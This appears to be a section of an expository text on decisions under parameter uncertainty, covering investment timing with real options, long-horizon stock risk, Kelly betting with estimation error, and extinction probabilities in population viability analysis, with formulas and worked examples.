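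Businesses often run a trial to learn whether a project is profitable. Kwon and Lippman (2010), in *Acquisition of Project-Specific Assets with Bayesian Updating*, give the example of the American steel maker Nucor, which built a pilot plant for a new casting method in 1989 and added more plants from 1992. In their model, a firm runs a small project whose average profit is either positive or negative, and updates the probability that the average is positive as profits come in. The firm expands the project if this probability rises to an upper threshold and abandons it if the probability falls to a lower one.

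More noise in the profits brings the two thresholds closer together. The firm then settles for weaker evidence, because better evidence would take too long to collect. The evidence also arrives more slowly, so the time to a decision does not necessarily fall. Kwon and Lippman find that more noise lengthens the average time to a decision when noise is low, but can lengthen or shorten it when noise is high, depending on the other parameters.

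### When noise alone is a reason to wait

In the example above, only model risk can justify waiting, because the shocks that the investor sees while waiting affect other projects. If those shocks change the value of the project the investor is considering, process noise can justify waiting too.

Suppose the investor can buy an asset at a fixed price, and its value today exceeds that price by 0.01. Before the next chance to buy, the value will change by a random amount with mean zero and a predictive variance of 0.01. The investor will see the entire change before paying, so s is now 0.1 and waiting is worth 0.035 more than buying now. This holds however much of the variance is process noise, even if all of it is.

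In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) worked out how long to wait before making an investment that can't be undone. Their first example is a proposed canal through Everglades National Park. Building it would permanently damage the ecology, while a government that waits can still build later. They argue that the government should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some positive amount. If it could undo the investment and recover the whole cost, waiting would have no value.

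In the simplest version of the model, an investor may at any time pay a fixed cost I for a project worth V. The logarithm of V follows a random walk with drift in continuous time. The investor observes V and knows both μ and σ², so there is no model risk and v is zero. The investor is risk-neutral and discounts the future at the interest rate ρ.

Consider a rule of investing when V first reaches some threshold C. The investor will then gain C − I, but has to discount it by an uncertain time. The trick is to find a power of V that grows on average at exactly the rate of interest. The expected growth rate of V to the power β is μβ + σ²β²/2, which equals ρ when:

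β = (−μ + √(μ² + 2ρσ²))/σ²

With this β, the discounted value of V to the power β neither rises nor falls on average. The expected discount factor up to the time of investment must then be (V/C)^β, and the rule is worth (C − I)(V/C)^β today. Choosing C to make this as large as possible gives the threshold:

V* = I × β/(β − 1)

For example, suppose the interest rate is 4%, the project's payout rate is 4% and its volatility σ is 20%. The payout rate is the yearly income from owning the project, as a share of V, and an investor who waits forgoes that income. Because the payout provides the whole normal return, V has no expected growth. Its logarithm then has a drift of μ = −σ²/2 = −0.02, because high outcomes count for more in the average of V than in the average of its logarithm. With these numbers, β is 2, so the investor should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

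A project worth exactly its cost has a net present value of zero, so in a conventional appraisal the decision hardly matters. In this example, however, the right to invest in it later is worth a quarter of the cost, because the investor can gain from a large rise in V but walk away from a fall of any size. The threshold for investing would be 1.42 times the cost with a volatility of 10%, and 2.76 times with 30%. More noise therefore lengthens the wait, whereas it shortened the wait when it only hid μ.

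McDonald and Siegel found that the twofold threshold applies whenever V has no expected growth and σ² equals the interest rate. The threshold is lower if V is expected to shrink. With both σ² and the interest rate at 0.02, it drops to about 1.2 if the expected decline is 5% a year, and to 1.04 if the decline is 25% a year. McDonald and Siegel also allow for the chance that V suddenly falls to zero, as it might if a competitor released a better product. This risk has the same effect on the threshold as a higher interest rate. In the 4% example, a 4% annual risk of such a fall would lower the threshold from 2 to 1.64.

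If investors are risk-averse and a project tends to do well when the stock market does, greater volatility can make the option to invest less valuable by raising the return they require, and with it the discount rate. In the published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986) assume risk-averse investors with well-diversified holdings and still find reasonable cases in which it is best to wait until the benefits are twice the costs.

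The case for waiting depends on how much the investor will find out, before paying, about what the project will be worth. This includes both new information about the growth rate μ and noise that permanently changes the project's value V.

### An unknown drift

An investor who does not know μ has both reasons to wait. *Investment timing under incomplete information* (Décamps, Mariotti and Villeneuve, 2005) studies an investor who knows a project's exact current value but not its drift, and who can pay a fixed cost to receive that value. *Uncertainty over Uncertainty in Environmental Policy Adoption* (2023) applies the same reasoning to a government choosing when to make a single, permanent cut in emissions. The social cost of pollution is subject to random shocks, and the government has to infer the cost's drift from its past movements.

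*The Optimal Value of Waiting to Invest* (Roche, 2003) directly extends McDonald and Siegel's model. Growth is either high or low, and the investor's belief is the probability p that it is high. Changes in V move p by an amount proportional to p(1 − p) and to the gap between the two growth rates divided by σ. The belief therefore changes fastest when the investor is least certain, and more slowly when the process is noisier.

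Gierens and Neumann (2025), in *An Irreversible Investment Problem with Incomplete Information about Profitability*, give the belief explicitly. Let μ₁ be the high drift of the logarithm and μ₀ the low one, and let G be total log growth over t years. The odds of high growth, p/(1 − p), are then:

new odds = old odds × exp[(μ₁ − μ₀)(G − t(μ₁ + μ₀)/2)/σ²]

In the earlier example, suppose instead that V's expected growth rate is either 2% or −2% a year, with equal probability, so that it still averages zero. The interest rate is still 4% and the volatility 20%. The log drifts are then 0 and −0.04. An investor who knew the growth rate would invest once V reached 3.41 times the cost if the rate was high, or 1.58 times if it was low. The threshold is higher for the better project because an investor loses less by waiting when V is growing.

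An investor who is unsure of the growth rate needs a threshold for every value of p. Décamps and colleagues showed that these thresholds form a continuous boundary that never falls as p rises. In the example, the boundary rises from 1.58 when p is zero to 3.41 when p is one. The investor should wait while the pair (V, p) is below the boundary and invest when it reaches the boundary.

The best decision therefore depends on the project's history as well as its current value. If V is the same after one year as it was at the start, p rises from 50% to 50.5%. If V is the same after ten years, p is 55%, because a project with low growth would probably have lost a good deal of its value by then. The investor learns very little even from ten years of data, because the two growth rates differ by four percentage points and it would take a hundred years for the gap in accumulated growth to reach two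 standard deviations of the accumulated noise.

### Does an uncertain drift delay investment?

Décamps and colleagues also claimed that an investor is always better off with an uncertain drift than with a certain one equal to its average. In the example, a project that might grow or shrink by 2% would always be a better opportunity than one certain to do neither. In *Comment on Investment Timing Under Incomplete Information*, Klein (2009) disputed this and a second claim, that uncertainty about the drift always delays investment. Klein solved the problem analytically and gave a numerical example in which both claims fail.

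According to Klein, an uncertain drift has two effects, one from the uncertainty itself and one from learning. Both disputed claims hold only if the effect of learning is larger. A calculation with the 2% example shows how uncertainty about the drift can harm even a risk-neutral investor.

Suppose the project costs 1 and the investor will buy when V reaches 2, whatever happens in the meantime. If V is now 1.8 and expected growth is known to be zero, this plan is worth 0.810. If the growth rate is equally likely to be 2% or -2%, the plan is worth 0.806, the average of 0.862 with growth and 0.750 with decline. Uncertainty lowers the value here because the longer wait under decline reduces it more than the shorter wait under growth raises it. Further from the threshold, uncertainty raises the value. If V is now 1, the plan is worth 0.250 with certain growth and 0.263 with uncertain growth.

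The same effect applies to the threshold. The two growth rates have β values of 1.41 and 2.73, which average 2.07, slightly more than the value of 2 for the average growth rate. An investor who cannot learn therefore stops gaining from waiting for a small further rise in V at 1.93 times the cost instead of 2 times. Without learning, uncertainty about the growth rate brings investment forward. Learning has the opposite effect, because an investor who watches V can hold out for more if growth looks high and settle for less if it looks low.

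In the same year as Klein's comment, Villeneuve, Mariotti and Décamps (2009), in *Investment Timing Under Incomplete Information: Erratum*, reported a mistake in the proof of Theorem 5.1 of their original paper. Roche had already reported results from a similar model that fit Klein's argument better than the original claims. In Roche's model, the option could be worth more or less to an investor who updated the belief than to one who never did, but the investor who never updated always waited for a higher value. Klein's counterexample shows that neither of the disputed claims always holds, so an investor cannot assume that doubt about the growth rate is a reason to wait longer.

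In McDonald and Siegel's model, more noise always makes the option more valuable to a risk-neutral investor. Décamps and colleagues found that this is not always true when the drift is unknown. Roche explains that noise has a direct effect, increasing the chance of a large rise in V, and an indirect effect, slowing learning. The direct effect was larger in Roche's simulations.

### When profits arrive over time

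In all these models, the investor receives the project's current value on the day of investment, so later growth doesn't affect the payoff. *Optimal Stopping for a Diffusion with Unobserved Bernoulli Drift* (2026) keeps this feature in a more abstract setting, where the payoff depends only on the elapsed time and the final position of the observed process. This assumption suits an owner who can sell a finished project at a market price. It fits less well when a firm builds a factory to run it, because the factory's value depends heavily on how fast its profits grow in the years afterwards.

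Gierens and Neumann study an investor who pays a cost I and then receives a stream of profits that grows at one of two possible average rates. If a is the expected growth rate and X is the current yearly profit, the stream is worth X/(ρ − a). The investor observes X but not the value of the stream, because nobody knows a.

This reverses the direction of the boundary. Suppose the project costs 100 and the other numbers are the same as before, with an interest rate of 4%, a volatility of 20% and expected growth of either −2% or 2%. An investor who knew that growth was low would invest once yearly profit reached 9.5, and one who knew it was high would invest at 6.8. The corresponding project values are still 158 and 341. The value threshold is higher when growth is high, but each unit of current profit is then worth three times as much, so the profit threshold is lower. Gierens and Neumann prove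 that the profit threshold falls continuously as the investor becomes more confident of high growth.

They also derive a lower limit for the threshold at each belief. With equal odds, the investor should wait for a profit of at least 8.4 a year. If growth were certain to be zero, 8.0 would be enough. Uncertainty about growth therefore delays investment in this example, even though it raises the project's expected value. At a profit of 8.4, the project is worth 140 if growth is low and 420 if it is high, an average of 280, but it may still be too early to pay the 100 it costs.

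Gierens and Neumann computed the full boundary for four sets of parameters, with an interest rate of 5%, high growth of 3%, low growth of −5% or −15%, and a volatility of 5% or 10%. In all their numerical experiments, the investor waited for higher profits before investing when the gap between the growth rates was larger relative to the noise. The investor learns faster in those cases, so waiting for the same length of time brings more information.

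They also found that knowing the true growth rate at the outset would generally make an investor better off by a single-digit percentage of the project's cost, or less. The gain was smaller when learning was fast, since the investor would soon find out the rate anyway, and zero when profits were high enough to justify investing at either growth rate.

Their parameters allow unusually fast learning. The two growth rates become two standard deviations apart within about six years in the slowest case and four months in the fastest. Advance knowledge is not worth much more in the example with 2% growth or decline, where the same separation takes a hundred years. At a profit of 7 a year, the project is worth 117 if growth is low and 350 if it is high, but knowing which in advance would be worth less than 2% of the cost. An investor who doesn't know the growth rate and waits for profits to reach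 8.4 does almost as well as one who does know it, because that threshold is not far from the best one in either case.

More data may therefore not be worth much even when model risk makes up a large share of a forecast's uncertainty. In the 2% example, most of the uncertainty is about how good an investment the project will be, and comparatively little affects when to invest. The same is true in the value-of-information formula. Raising the familiar market's expected gain from 0.01 to 0.05 would leave v and σ² unchanged, but one more result would then have almost no chance of changing the decision.

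### Shocks that may not last

So far, every shock to V or to profits has been permanent, meaning that later growth starts from the new level. In practice, profits also rise and fall for temporary reasons, such as a competitor's strike or a cold winter. Like measurement error, a temporary shock does not carry into later growth, but it does change how much money the firm receives. An investor who sees profits jump often cannot tell at first which kind of shock caused it.

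Suppose a project's yearly profit rises from 8 to 12. Half of such rises are permanent, and the rest last two years on average and end suddenly, with the same chance of ending at any moment. At an interest rate of 4%, the project is worth 300 if the rise is permanent and 207 if it is temporary, for an average of 254. If the project costs 250, investing now gains about 4. Waiting two years, and investing only if profits are still at 12, gains about 16 in today's money.

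The longer the higher profit lasts, the more likely it is that the rise is permanent. After two years the probability is 73%, and the project's expected value has risen from 254 to 275. The investor may then have good reason to invest even though profits have not changed since the rise. If profits had fallen permanently by 0.5 in the meantime, the expected value would still be 263, so investing can make sense even after a decline. In a standard model with permanent shocks and known parameters, the investor invests only when profits reach a new high.

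This explains why firms may notice good news quickly but respond to it slowly. It also means that a long record does not eliminate model risk. An investor might know from experience that exactly half of all shocks last, and how long the others take to fade, but would still have to wait to learn whether the latest one will last.

### Learning without waiting

In Roche's model, the investor can learn about μ by waiting or by paying for a signal about the project, for instance by hiring consultants. The investor buys more information when less sure which growth rate is the true one, and less when the project is volatile. Roche finds that buying information delays the decision, because the chance to learn faster makes waiting more valuable and so raises the threshold for investing.

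Investing can itself provide information. A firm entering a foreign market may learn more from opening one shop than from years of watching other firms' shops. *An irreversible investment problem with a learning-by-doing feature* (2024) models a project of unknown value in which the investor can commit money bit by bit and learns faster with more money in the project. Under certain conditions on how quickly learning speeds up, the best strategy is to invest gradually, adding money when optimism reaches a threshold that depends on the amount already invested. The investor adds just enough to stay at the threshold, and stops when the news is bad.

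When investing in a project reveals information about its growth rate μ, a firm can't simply compare investing now with waiting for data, because part of the return on early spending is information. Large noise still slows learning, and the firm still can't recover what it has spent. But if it would learn nothing about μ until it invested something, uncertainty about μ would give it no reason to delay a small first investment.

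## How much to hold in stocks when the expected return is uncertain

A saver can put any share of their wealth into stocks and change it the next day, unlike a firm that builds a factory and can't take its money back. So the saver must decide how much to hold as well as when to buy. Uncertainty about the expected return matters a great deal to savers who fix their holdings for decades, but it has no effect on how much to hold for one kind of investor who keeps adjusting.

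### US stock returns from 1802 to 2007

Financial advisers often recommend more stocks to people who will invest for longer, reasoning that good and bad years offset each other. US history seems to support them. Using Jeremy Siegel's data on annual US stock returns after inflation from 1802 to 2007, Pastor and Stambaugh found that the variance of 30-year returns, divided by 30, was only 0.28 times the variance of one-year returns. If each year's return were independent of the others, a ratio that low would occur about 1% of the time.

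This ratio estimates the true variance, not the predictive variance that matters to investors. If μ is constant, parameter uncertainty multiplies the per-year variance at a 50-year horizon by 1.243.

In Pastor and Stambaugh's full model, the expected return changes over time. Let μ(t) be the expected return for the coming year, and μ its long-run mean:

r(t+1) = μ(t) + u(t+1)

μ(t+1) = μ + β[μ(t) − μ] + w(t+1)

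Here r is the log return, u is its unexpected part and w is a shock to the expected return. The persistence β, which is between zero and one, determines how long such shocks last. If β is 0.9, half of a shock remains after six or seven years.

The two shocks usually have opposite signs. When investors start to demand a higher return on stocks, prices fall at once, and anyone holding stocks from then on earns more. With β at 0.9, a rise of one percentage point in the expected return eventually adds ten points to total returns, which can make up for much of the fall in prices. This mean reversion is the main reason to think stocks are safer in the long run.

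Investors cannot observe μ(t) directly. Pastor and Stambaugh gave their investors three predictors of it: the dividend yield, the latest change in long-term bond yields, and the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Together they explained only 5.6% of the variation in annual returns. The predictive variance then has five components, which the table gives per year for Pastor and Stambaugh's main set of priors.

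| Component | Where it comes from | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | Unexpected returns, u | 0.0260 | 0.0260 |
| Mean reversion | Higher returns after a fall in prices | −0.0401 | −0.0536 |
| Future expected returns | Shocks to μ(t) still to come | 0.0286 | 0.0531 |
| Current expected return | Not observing today's μ(t) | 0.0096 | 0.0094 |
| Estimation risk | Not knowing μ, β and the other parameters | 0.0158 | 0.0185 |
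| Total | | 0.0399 | 0.0534 |

At a one-year horizon, the total variance is 0.0293, and about nine-tenths of it comes from independent noise. The variance per year is 36% higher at 25 years and 82% higher at 50.

The first three components would remain even if the investor knew every parameter and today's expected return, so they are process noise. They add up to 0.0260 at one year, 0.0145 at 25 years and 0.0255 at 50. The last two components are model risk, which rises from 0.0033 at one year to 0.0254 at 25 years and 0.0279 at 50. The advisers are right that process noise shrinks over 25 years, but model risk grows by more.

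Pastor and Stambaugh emphasise the uncertainty about future expected returns, which is the largest positive component at both horizons. Both this uncertainty and mean reversion arise because μ(t) changes. Mean reversion builds up sooner, so the noise per year first falls and then rises.

The noise components are averages over all the parameter values consistent with the data, and some unlikely values raise these averages considerably. Pastor and Stambaugh estimate a 76% probability that an investor who learned the true parameters would find 30-year returns less variable per year than one-year returns. So an investor can believe that stocks are probably safer in the long run and still be right to treat them as riskier, because the less likely cases are so much worse.

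The size of the effect depends on the model. Other priors gave increases of 45% to 96% at 50 years. A second version of the model, in which one predictor of returns is missing from the data, gave increases of 30% to 50%. Pastor and Stambaugh conclude that the variance per year at 50 years is at least 1.3 times the one-year variance. When they averaged over eight models with different sets of observed predictors, the ratio was 1.24 in the annual data.

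Earlier studies that allowed for parameter uncertainty still found stocks safer over long horizons, but they assumed that anyone who knew the parameters could work out μ(t) exactly from the observed predictors. With quarterly data from 1952 to 2006, this assumption gives a 50-year variance ratio of 0.6, and allowing for a missing predictor raises the ratio to between 1.3 and 1.4. The missing predictor can be weak; in one version with annual data, the investor thought it unlikely to explain more than another 2% of the variation in returns.

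Company finance chiefs also seem to think long horizons are riskier. In 33 quarterly surveys from 2002 to 2010, they gave ranges for the average annual return on stocks over the next year and the next ten years. If they thought stocks were equally volatile at both horizons, their one-year standard deviation would be 3.2 times their ten-year one. The ratio never exceeded 2.14, which implies they saw at least twice as much variance per year over ten years as over one. However, they may simply have given one-year ranges that were too narrow.

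### Funds that sell stocks as retirement approaches

Target-date funds hold mostly stocks for young savers and move the money into safer assets on a fixed schedule. In 2010 they managed about $280 billion. Pastor and Stambaugh worked out the best schedule for a fairly cautious investor, with a relative risk aversion of 8, who chooses a first and a last stock allocation in advance and moves between them in a straight line. The alternative to stocks is a safe asset that pays 2% a year after inflation.

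An investor who treats the estimated parameters as exact starts with about 85% in stocks when retirement is 25 or 30 years away, and ends with 30–40%. Actual funds follow much the same path. If the investor allows for parameter uncertainty, the best schedule falls from 57% to 7% over a 30-year horizon and from 62% to 33% over a 15-year horizon, so the investor with more time should hold less in stocks both at the start and at retirement. Regular savings from wages raise the starting allocations, but the pattern is similar, with stocks falling from 100% to 14% over 23 years and from 93% to 3% over 30.

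These schedules would slope downwards even without mean reversion. The investor has to decide today how much to hold in a distant year, and the expected return for that year is harder to foresee than next year's. An investor who could decide later would not need to choose 7% three decades ahead. Pastor and Stambaugh acknowledge that a fixed schedule is not the best policy, but study it because so many savers use one.

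### The case that stocks are safer in the long run

In *On the Long-Run Volatility of Stocks* (2018), Carvalho, Lopes and McCulloch used the same type of model and reached the opposite conclusion for the US market, under priors they consider plausible. Their 2015 working version, *On the Long Run Volatility of Stocks*, shows how the priors affect the result.

Carvalho and colleagues used the same two centuries of returns but at first left out the predictors. How the predictive variance per year changes with the horizon then depends mainly on β and on the correlation between the shocks u and w. With a correlation of zero, the returns look like independent draws and the variance per year rises with the horizon. When they required the correlation to be negative, as finance theory suggests, the variance per year fell for about 30 years and then began to rise, but at 50 years it was still below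 its one-year level. This was true both for a prior that treated all negative correlations as about equally likely and for one concentrated around −0.8.

Carvalho and colleagues checked whether requiring a negative correlation guaranteed the result. Before seeing any data, an investor with the stronger prior would have thought stocks riskier over long horizons, and the data reversed this view. They also shuffled the annual returns 1,000 times, which keeps the same good and bad years but removes any tendency for one to follow the other. The estimated correlation in a shuffled series was close to zero. Adding Pastor and Stambaugh's three predictors, or letting volatility change over time, did not change the conclusion.

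The answer depends on β, about which the returns contain little information. When Carvalho and colleagues fixed β, stocks were safer over long horizons for values between 0.1 and 0.93, and riskier for values of 0.94 or more. Half of a shock to the expected return disappears in about four years when β is 0.85 and in about eleven when it is 0.94, and two centuries of noisy returns do not distinguish well between these values. Pastor and Stambaugh's estimates of β centred on about 0.9, with some probability on the higher values that make stocks riskier over long horizons.

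Carvalho and colleagues argue that a very high β is unreasonable because it makes future expected returns too uncertain. With β at 0.945, the 95% range for the expected annual return 30 years ahead runs from −6.5% to 19%. With their weaker prior, it runs from −3% to 15%, which they think is probably still too wide. An investor who believes stocks can never have a lower expected return than safe assets would exclude the bottom of both ranges and see less long-run risk.

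Economic theory can supply a prior where the data are weak, but different theories imply different priors. *Are stocks riskier over the long run?* compares investors whose priors come from different models of the economy. Two of these models strengthen the belief in mean reversion and make stocks look safer at long horizons: habit formation, in which people judge their spending against what they are used to, and prospect theory, in which people feel losses more strongly than equal gains. Investors who believe the long-run risk model, in which the economy has small but lasting changes in growth, see weaker mean reversion and riskier stocks.

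The choice of prior changes the share a saver would hold in stocks by about 20 percentage points. Carvalho and colleagues consider an investor with a relative risk aversion of 5 who buys stocks and safe bonds and leaves them alone for 30 years. With their stronger prior, this investor puts more than 70% in stocks. The figure is about 50% with independent returns and slightly less with β at 0.945. The US record alone is unlikely to settle which prior is right. Both sides agree that past long-run variance understates the risk of stocks, because it leaves out uncertainty about the parameters.

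All these estimates also rely on data from a country whose stock market did well. *Long-Horizon Investing, Part 2* (Advisor Perspectives, 2023) reports that Aizhan Anarkulova and colleagues resampled returns from a broad set of developed countries and estimated a more than 12% chance of losing money after inflation over 30 years. Anyone who estimates μ from US data alone assumes that future returns will resemble past US returns more than those of other rich countries.

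### The Kelly rule

An investor who can keep adjusting their holdings and wants the fastest long-run growth in wealth follows the Kelly rule. In 1956, John Kelly considered a gambler who bets repeatedly on a coin that favours them. Betting everything each time leads to ruin at the first loss, while very small bets waste the advantage. Kelly's solution was to bet the fraction of current wealth that maximises the average growth of its logarithm. At even odds with a probability p of winning, that fraction is 2p − 1, so a gambler with a 75% chance should bet half their wealth.

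If the gambler doesn't know p, the average growth from betting a fraction f is:

E[p] log(1 + f) + (1 − E[p]) log(1 − f)

The optimal bet depends only on the mean of p. A gambler who is certain that p is 0.75 and one who thinks it equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9 should both bet half their wealth on the next toss.

For stocks, let a be their expected return in excess of the safe interest rate. If ρ is that rate, a equals μ + σ²/2 − ρ, where σ²/2 converts average growth in the logarithm into average growth in the price. An investor who keeps a share f of their wealth in stocks then has average log growth, above the safe rate, of:

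growth = fa − f²σ²/2

The second term is the growth lost to volatility, which arises because a 50% loss takes a 100% gain to recover. Growth is highest when f = a/σ², and it then equals a²/(2σ²). This is half the square of the Sharpe ratio, S = a/σ, the expected excess return per unit of volatility. With a at 8% and σ at 20%, the Sharpe ratio is 0.4 and the highest growth is 8 percentage points a year above the safe rate. This requires a stake of 200%, so the investor has to borrow as much as they own.

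Browne and Whitt (1996), in *Portfolio choice and the Bayesian Kelly criterion*, extended the rule to unknown parameters. An investor with log utility, who values wealth by its logarithm, replaces the true value of a with its posterior mean m and stakes m/σ². As with the coin, growth is linear in the unknown quantity, so averaging over beliefs leaves only the mean, and v drops out. The stake also has no effect on what the investor learns, because everyone can see stock prices, whereas some firms have to open a shop to learn about a market.

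The result is exact for continuous trading. With 25 years of data and a σ of 20%, a flat prior gives a v of 0.0016. An investor who could trade only once a year would face a predictive variance of 0.0416 instead of 0.04 and would hold about 4% less in stocks.

The effect of v is much larger for investors who are more cautious and commit themselves in advance. Suppose an investor chooses a fixed share of stocks for k years, and rebalances only to keep that share constant. The log of final wealth then has a variance of f²(kσ² + k²v). With a relative risk aversion of γ, the best share is:

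f = m/[γσ² + (γ − 1)kv]

With log utility (γ = 1), v drops out of the formula at any horizon. With γ at 5 and m at 8%, the best share is 39% for one year but 20% for 30 years. If the investor knew that a was 8%, the best share would be 40% for both. This simple model has no mean reversion, but it shows why Pastor and Stambaugh's cautious investors hold less when they have longer to invest.

Even an investor with log utility has to consider v when buying and holding, because the share in stocks then changes with their returns and growth is no longer linear in μ. If borrowing is impossible, this investor should hold only stocks when the average estimate of μ − ρ is at least (σ² + kv)/2. In the example, that average is 0.06, so the investor should hold only stocks for horizons of up to 50 years and include some safe assets for longer horizons. If μ were known, there would be no such limit.

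### The cost of a poor estimate

Although v does not change the Kelly stake, it determines how much growth the investor loses by not knowing a. Suppose the investor has no prior and estimates a as the average excess return over the past n years. The error in this estimate has variance σ²/n. The stake is the estimate divided by σ², so the error in the stake has variance (σ²/n)/σ⁴, or 1/(nσ²).

A stake that misses the best one by d reduces growth by σ²d²/2. The average loss is therefore:

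(σ²/2) × 1/(nσ²) = 1/(2n)

Neither a nor σ appears in this result. With 25 years of data, the investor loses an average of 2 percentage points a year out of the 8 available when the Sharpe ratio is 0.4. With 6.25 years of data, the average loss is the full 8 points, and the investor would do as well holding only the safe asset.

An investor who stakes more than twice the best amount can expect slower growth than the safe asset offers. *Tackling estimation risk in Kelly investing using options* (Lillo, Mazzarisi and Tsaknaki, 2025) gives an example in which a stock either rises by half or falls by a third each round, with equal probability, while a bond pays 5%. The best stake is about 20% of wealth. An investor who wrongly believes that the stock will either triple or lose two-thirds of its value stakes 46%. This investor's log growth averages 4.7% a round, compared with 4.9% for the bond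 alone and 5.2% for the best stake.

The loss depends on the square of the error because growth is nearly flat around the best stake. Aldous and Bruss (2020), in *Gambling under unknown probabilities as a proxy for real world decisions*, find the same relationship in several kinds of bet. In one, two people estimate a probability differently and bet at odds halfway between their estimates, with stakes proportional to the difference. If both estimates are right on average, each person's expected gain is proportional to the other's error variance minus their own. Aldous and Bruss exclude unlikely events with large consequences, for which squared error is a poor guide.

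They also show that some gamblers should allow for the size of their error. A bookmaker sets one price for bets on an event and another for bets against it, and customers on average know the true probability. A bookmaker who is less sure of the probability should set a wider gap between the prices. The bookmaker's payoff isn't linear in the true probability, because customers bet more heavily on whichever side is underpriced. If the bookmaker's error is one-sixth as large as the customers' furthest disagreement from their average, the gap should be about 13% wider than with no error. Even then, expected profit falls by about 18%.

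With a prior, the Kelly investor's average loss becomes v/(2σ²) a year, or 1/(2n) when the prior is flat. Learning a exactly would be worth the same amount for the coming year.

The loss appears to be large when expected returns change over time, based on Pastor and Stambaugh's figures. Even with 206 years of data, their investor's estimate of the current expected return has a variance of about 0.0033, or a standard deviation of 5.8 percentage points. With a noise variance of 0.026, this implies a loss of about 6 percentage points a year compared with an investor who could observe μ(t). If μ were constant, an investor with only eight years of data would have the same annual loss.

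### Why investors stake less than the full amount

Many investors use fractional Kelly strategies. Davis and Lleo, in *Fractional Kelly Strategies in Continuous Time*, define these as putting a fraction of one's wealth in the Kelly portfolio and the rest in the safe asset. Estimation error is one reason to do so. If an investor multiplies the stake from the raw estimate by a fraction c, average growth above the safe rate is:

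cS² − c²(S² + 1/n)/2

The best fraction is S²/(S² + 1/n). The table gives average growth for a Sharpe ratio of 0.4, in percentage points a year above the safe rate.

| Years of data | Full stake | Half stake | Best fraction | Growth at best fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.0 | 3.5 | 0.44 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 0.62 | 4.9 |
| 25 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.80 | 6.4 |
| 50 | 7.0 | 5.8 | 0.89 | 7.1 |
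| 100 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.94 | 7.5 |

Halving the stake gives faster growth than the full stake when there are fewer than about 19 years of data. With more data, halving slows growth, but by no more than 2 percentage points a year, which is the loss for an investor who knows a exactly. A cautious investor may accept that loss to halve the volatility.

The best fraction depends on the true Sharpe ratio, which the investor doesn't know. A prior solves this problem. Suppose that before seeing any data the investor believes a has a mean of zero and a variance of τ². The posterior mean is then the raw estimate multiplied by:

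τ²/(τ² + σ²/n)

This pulls the estimate towards zero, which statisticians call shrinkage. With τ at 8 percentage points and 25 years of data, the multiplier is 0.8, the same as the best fraction in the table. If the raw estimate is 8%, the posterior mean is 6.4% and the stake is 160% instead of 200%. The investor follows the full Kelly rule with a better estimate, although the stake looks like fractional Kelly to anyone who uses the raw average.

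A prior mean of zero means that, before seeing any data, the investor expected stocks to do no better than the safe asset. If the investor had instead expected an excess return of 4%, with the same τ, the posterior mean would be 7.2% and the stake 180%. When the raw estimate is lower than the prior mean, shrinkage raises the stake.

*Optimal Betting* (Hakobyan and Lototsky, 2025) credits Rising and Wyner with this link between fractional Kelly and shrinking the estimated return towards the safe rate. It also describes Han, Yu and Mathew's finding that stakes based on raw estimates are too large on average when log returns are normal. One reason is that the investor divides by an estimated variance, and underestimating the variance raises the stake by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With 25 annual returns and a single stock index, this makes the average stake about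 9% too large. Daily data would remove most of this bias, but not the error in *a*.

Hakobyan and Lototsky derive fractional Kelly betting even when there is no estimation error. Their gambler knows the odds but dislikes uneven growth, and so maximizes the average growth rate minus a penalty for its variance. For the coin with a 75% chance of winning, one such penalty reduces the bet from 50% of wealth to about 20%. Average growth falls from 0.13 to 0.08 a toss, and the variance of growth falls from about 0.22 to 0.03.

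Two investors may therefore both stake half the Kelly amount for different reasons, one because of a short record and the other because of a dislike of process noise. More data should move the first investor towards the full stake, but not the second. If the volatility σ rises, the first should use a smaller fraction of the Kelly stake because past returns have become a poorer guide to a, while the second can keep the same fraction in the standard model of continuous trading. Davis and Lleo note that fractional Kelly may stop being the best strategy when asset prices do not follow a lognormal distribution.

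Lillo and colleagues propose using options to protect against estimation error. They add a put option, which pays out when the stock falls below a set price, to a market with one stock and one bond. When the investor's parameters are correct, the option makes no difference, because the stock and bond alone can reproduce the same returns. When the parameters are wrong, the portfolios with and without the option grow at different rates. Buying options does better if price moves turn out larger than the investor believed, and selling them does better if the moves are smaller.

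The investor doesn't know in advance which error they are making, so neither choice is always better. Lillo and colleagues find that a suitable mix of two Kelly portfolios is robust to such errors in the long run. Their model allows only two possible price moves each period, and they study errors in the size of those moves. For actual stocks, such an error is closer to a mistake about σ than about μ, so investors could correct it much sooner.

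## Endangered populations and the probability of extinction

Extinction is irreversible, so conservation biologists use growth forecasts to estimate the chance that a population will fall to a dangerously low level. This method is called population viability analysis. *A Practical Handbook for Population Viability Analysis* suggests setting the level at one individual for a species with separate sexes, or at a higher number at which people could still intervene.

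### A random walk towards a threshold

*Estimation of growth and extinction parameters for endangered species* (Dennis, Munholland and Scott, 1991) estimates extinction risk from a series of counts alone. In its model, the logarithm of the population is a random walk with drift μ and noise variance σ². As with Merton's stock returns, the estimate of μ depends only on the first and last counts, and its standard error is σ/√n.

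For example, surveyors in New Mexico counted 231 Knowlton's cacti in their sample plots in 1986 and 323 in 1997. The handbook fits a regression to all the counts, but the slope depends only on the first and last. It is log(323/231)/11, or 0.030 a year, with a standard error of 0.044, so there is about one chance in four that the cactus is in long-run decline.

Let d be the log distance from the present population to the threshold. If μ is zero or negative, the population is certain to reach the threshold sooner or later. If μ is positive, the probability is:

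chance of ever reaching the threshold = exp(−2μd/σ²)

The proof uses the same trick as the derivation of the investment threshold, but with a power of the population whose expected growth rate is zero. The expected growth rate of N^β is μβ + σ²β²/2, which is zero when β = −2μ/σ². With N measured in multiples of the threshold, N^β equals exp(βd) today, equals 1 if the population reaches the threshold, and shrinks to zero if the population instead grows without limit. Its expected value stays constant, so exp(βd) must equal the probability of reaching the threshold.

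For a limited horizon of k years, the probability is:

Φ[(−μk − d)/(σ√k)] + exp(−2μd/σ²) × Φ[(μk − d)/(σ√k)]

The first term is the chance that the population is below the threshold in year k. The second is the chance that it has touched the threshold and recovered, which still counts as extinction.

### From 1% to one in three

For a population with μ = 0.02, σ = 0.2 and a threshold at one hundredth of its present size, d is 4.6 and the chance of ever reaching the threshold is 1%. But if that μ is an estimate from 30 years of counts, its standard error is 0.037. With a flat prior, there is then a 29% chance that the true μ is negative, in which case extinction is certain.

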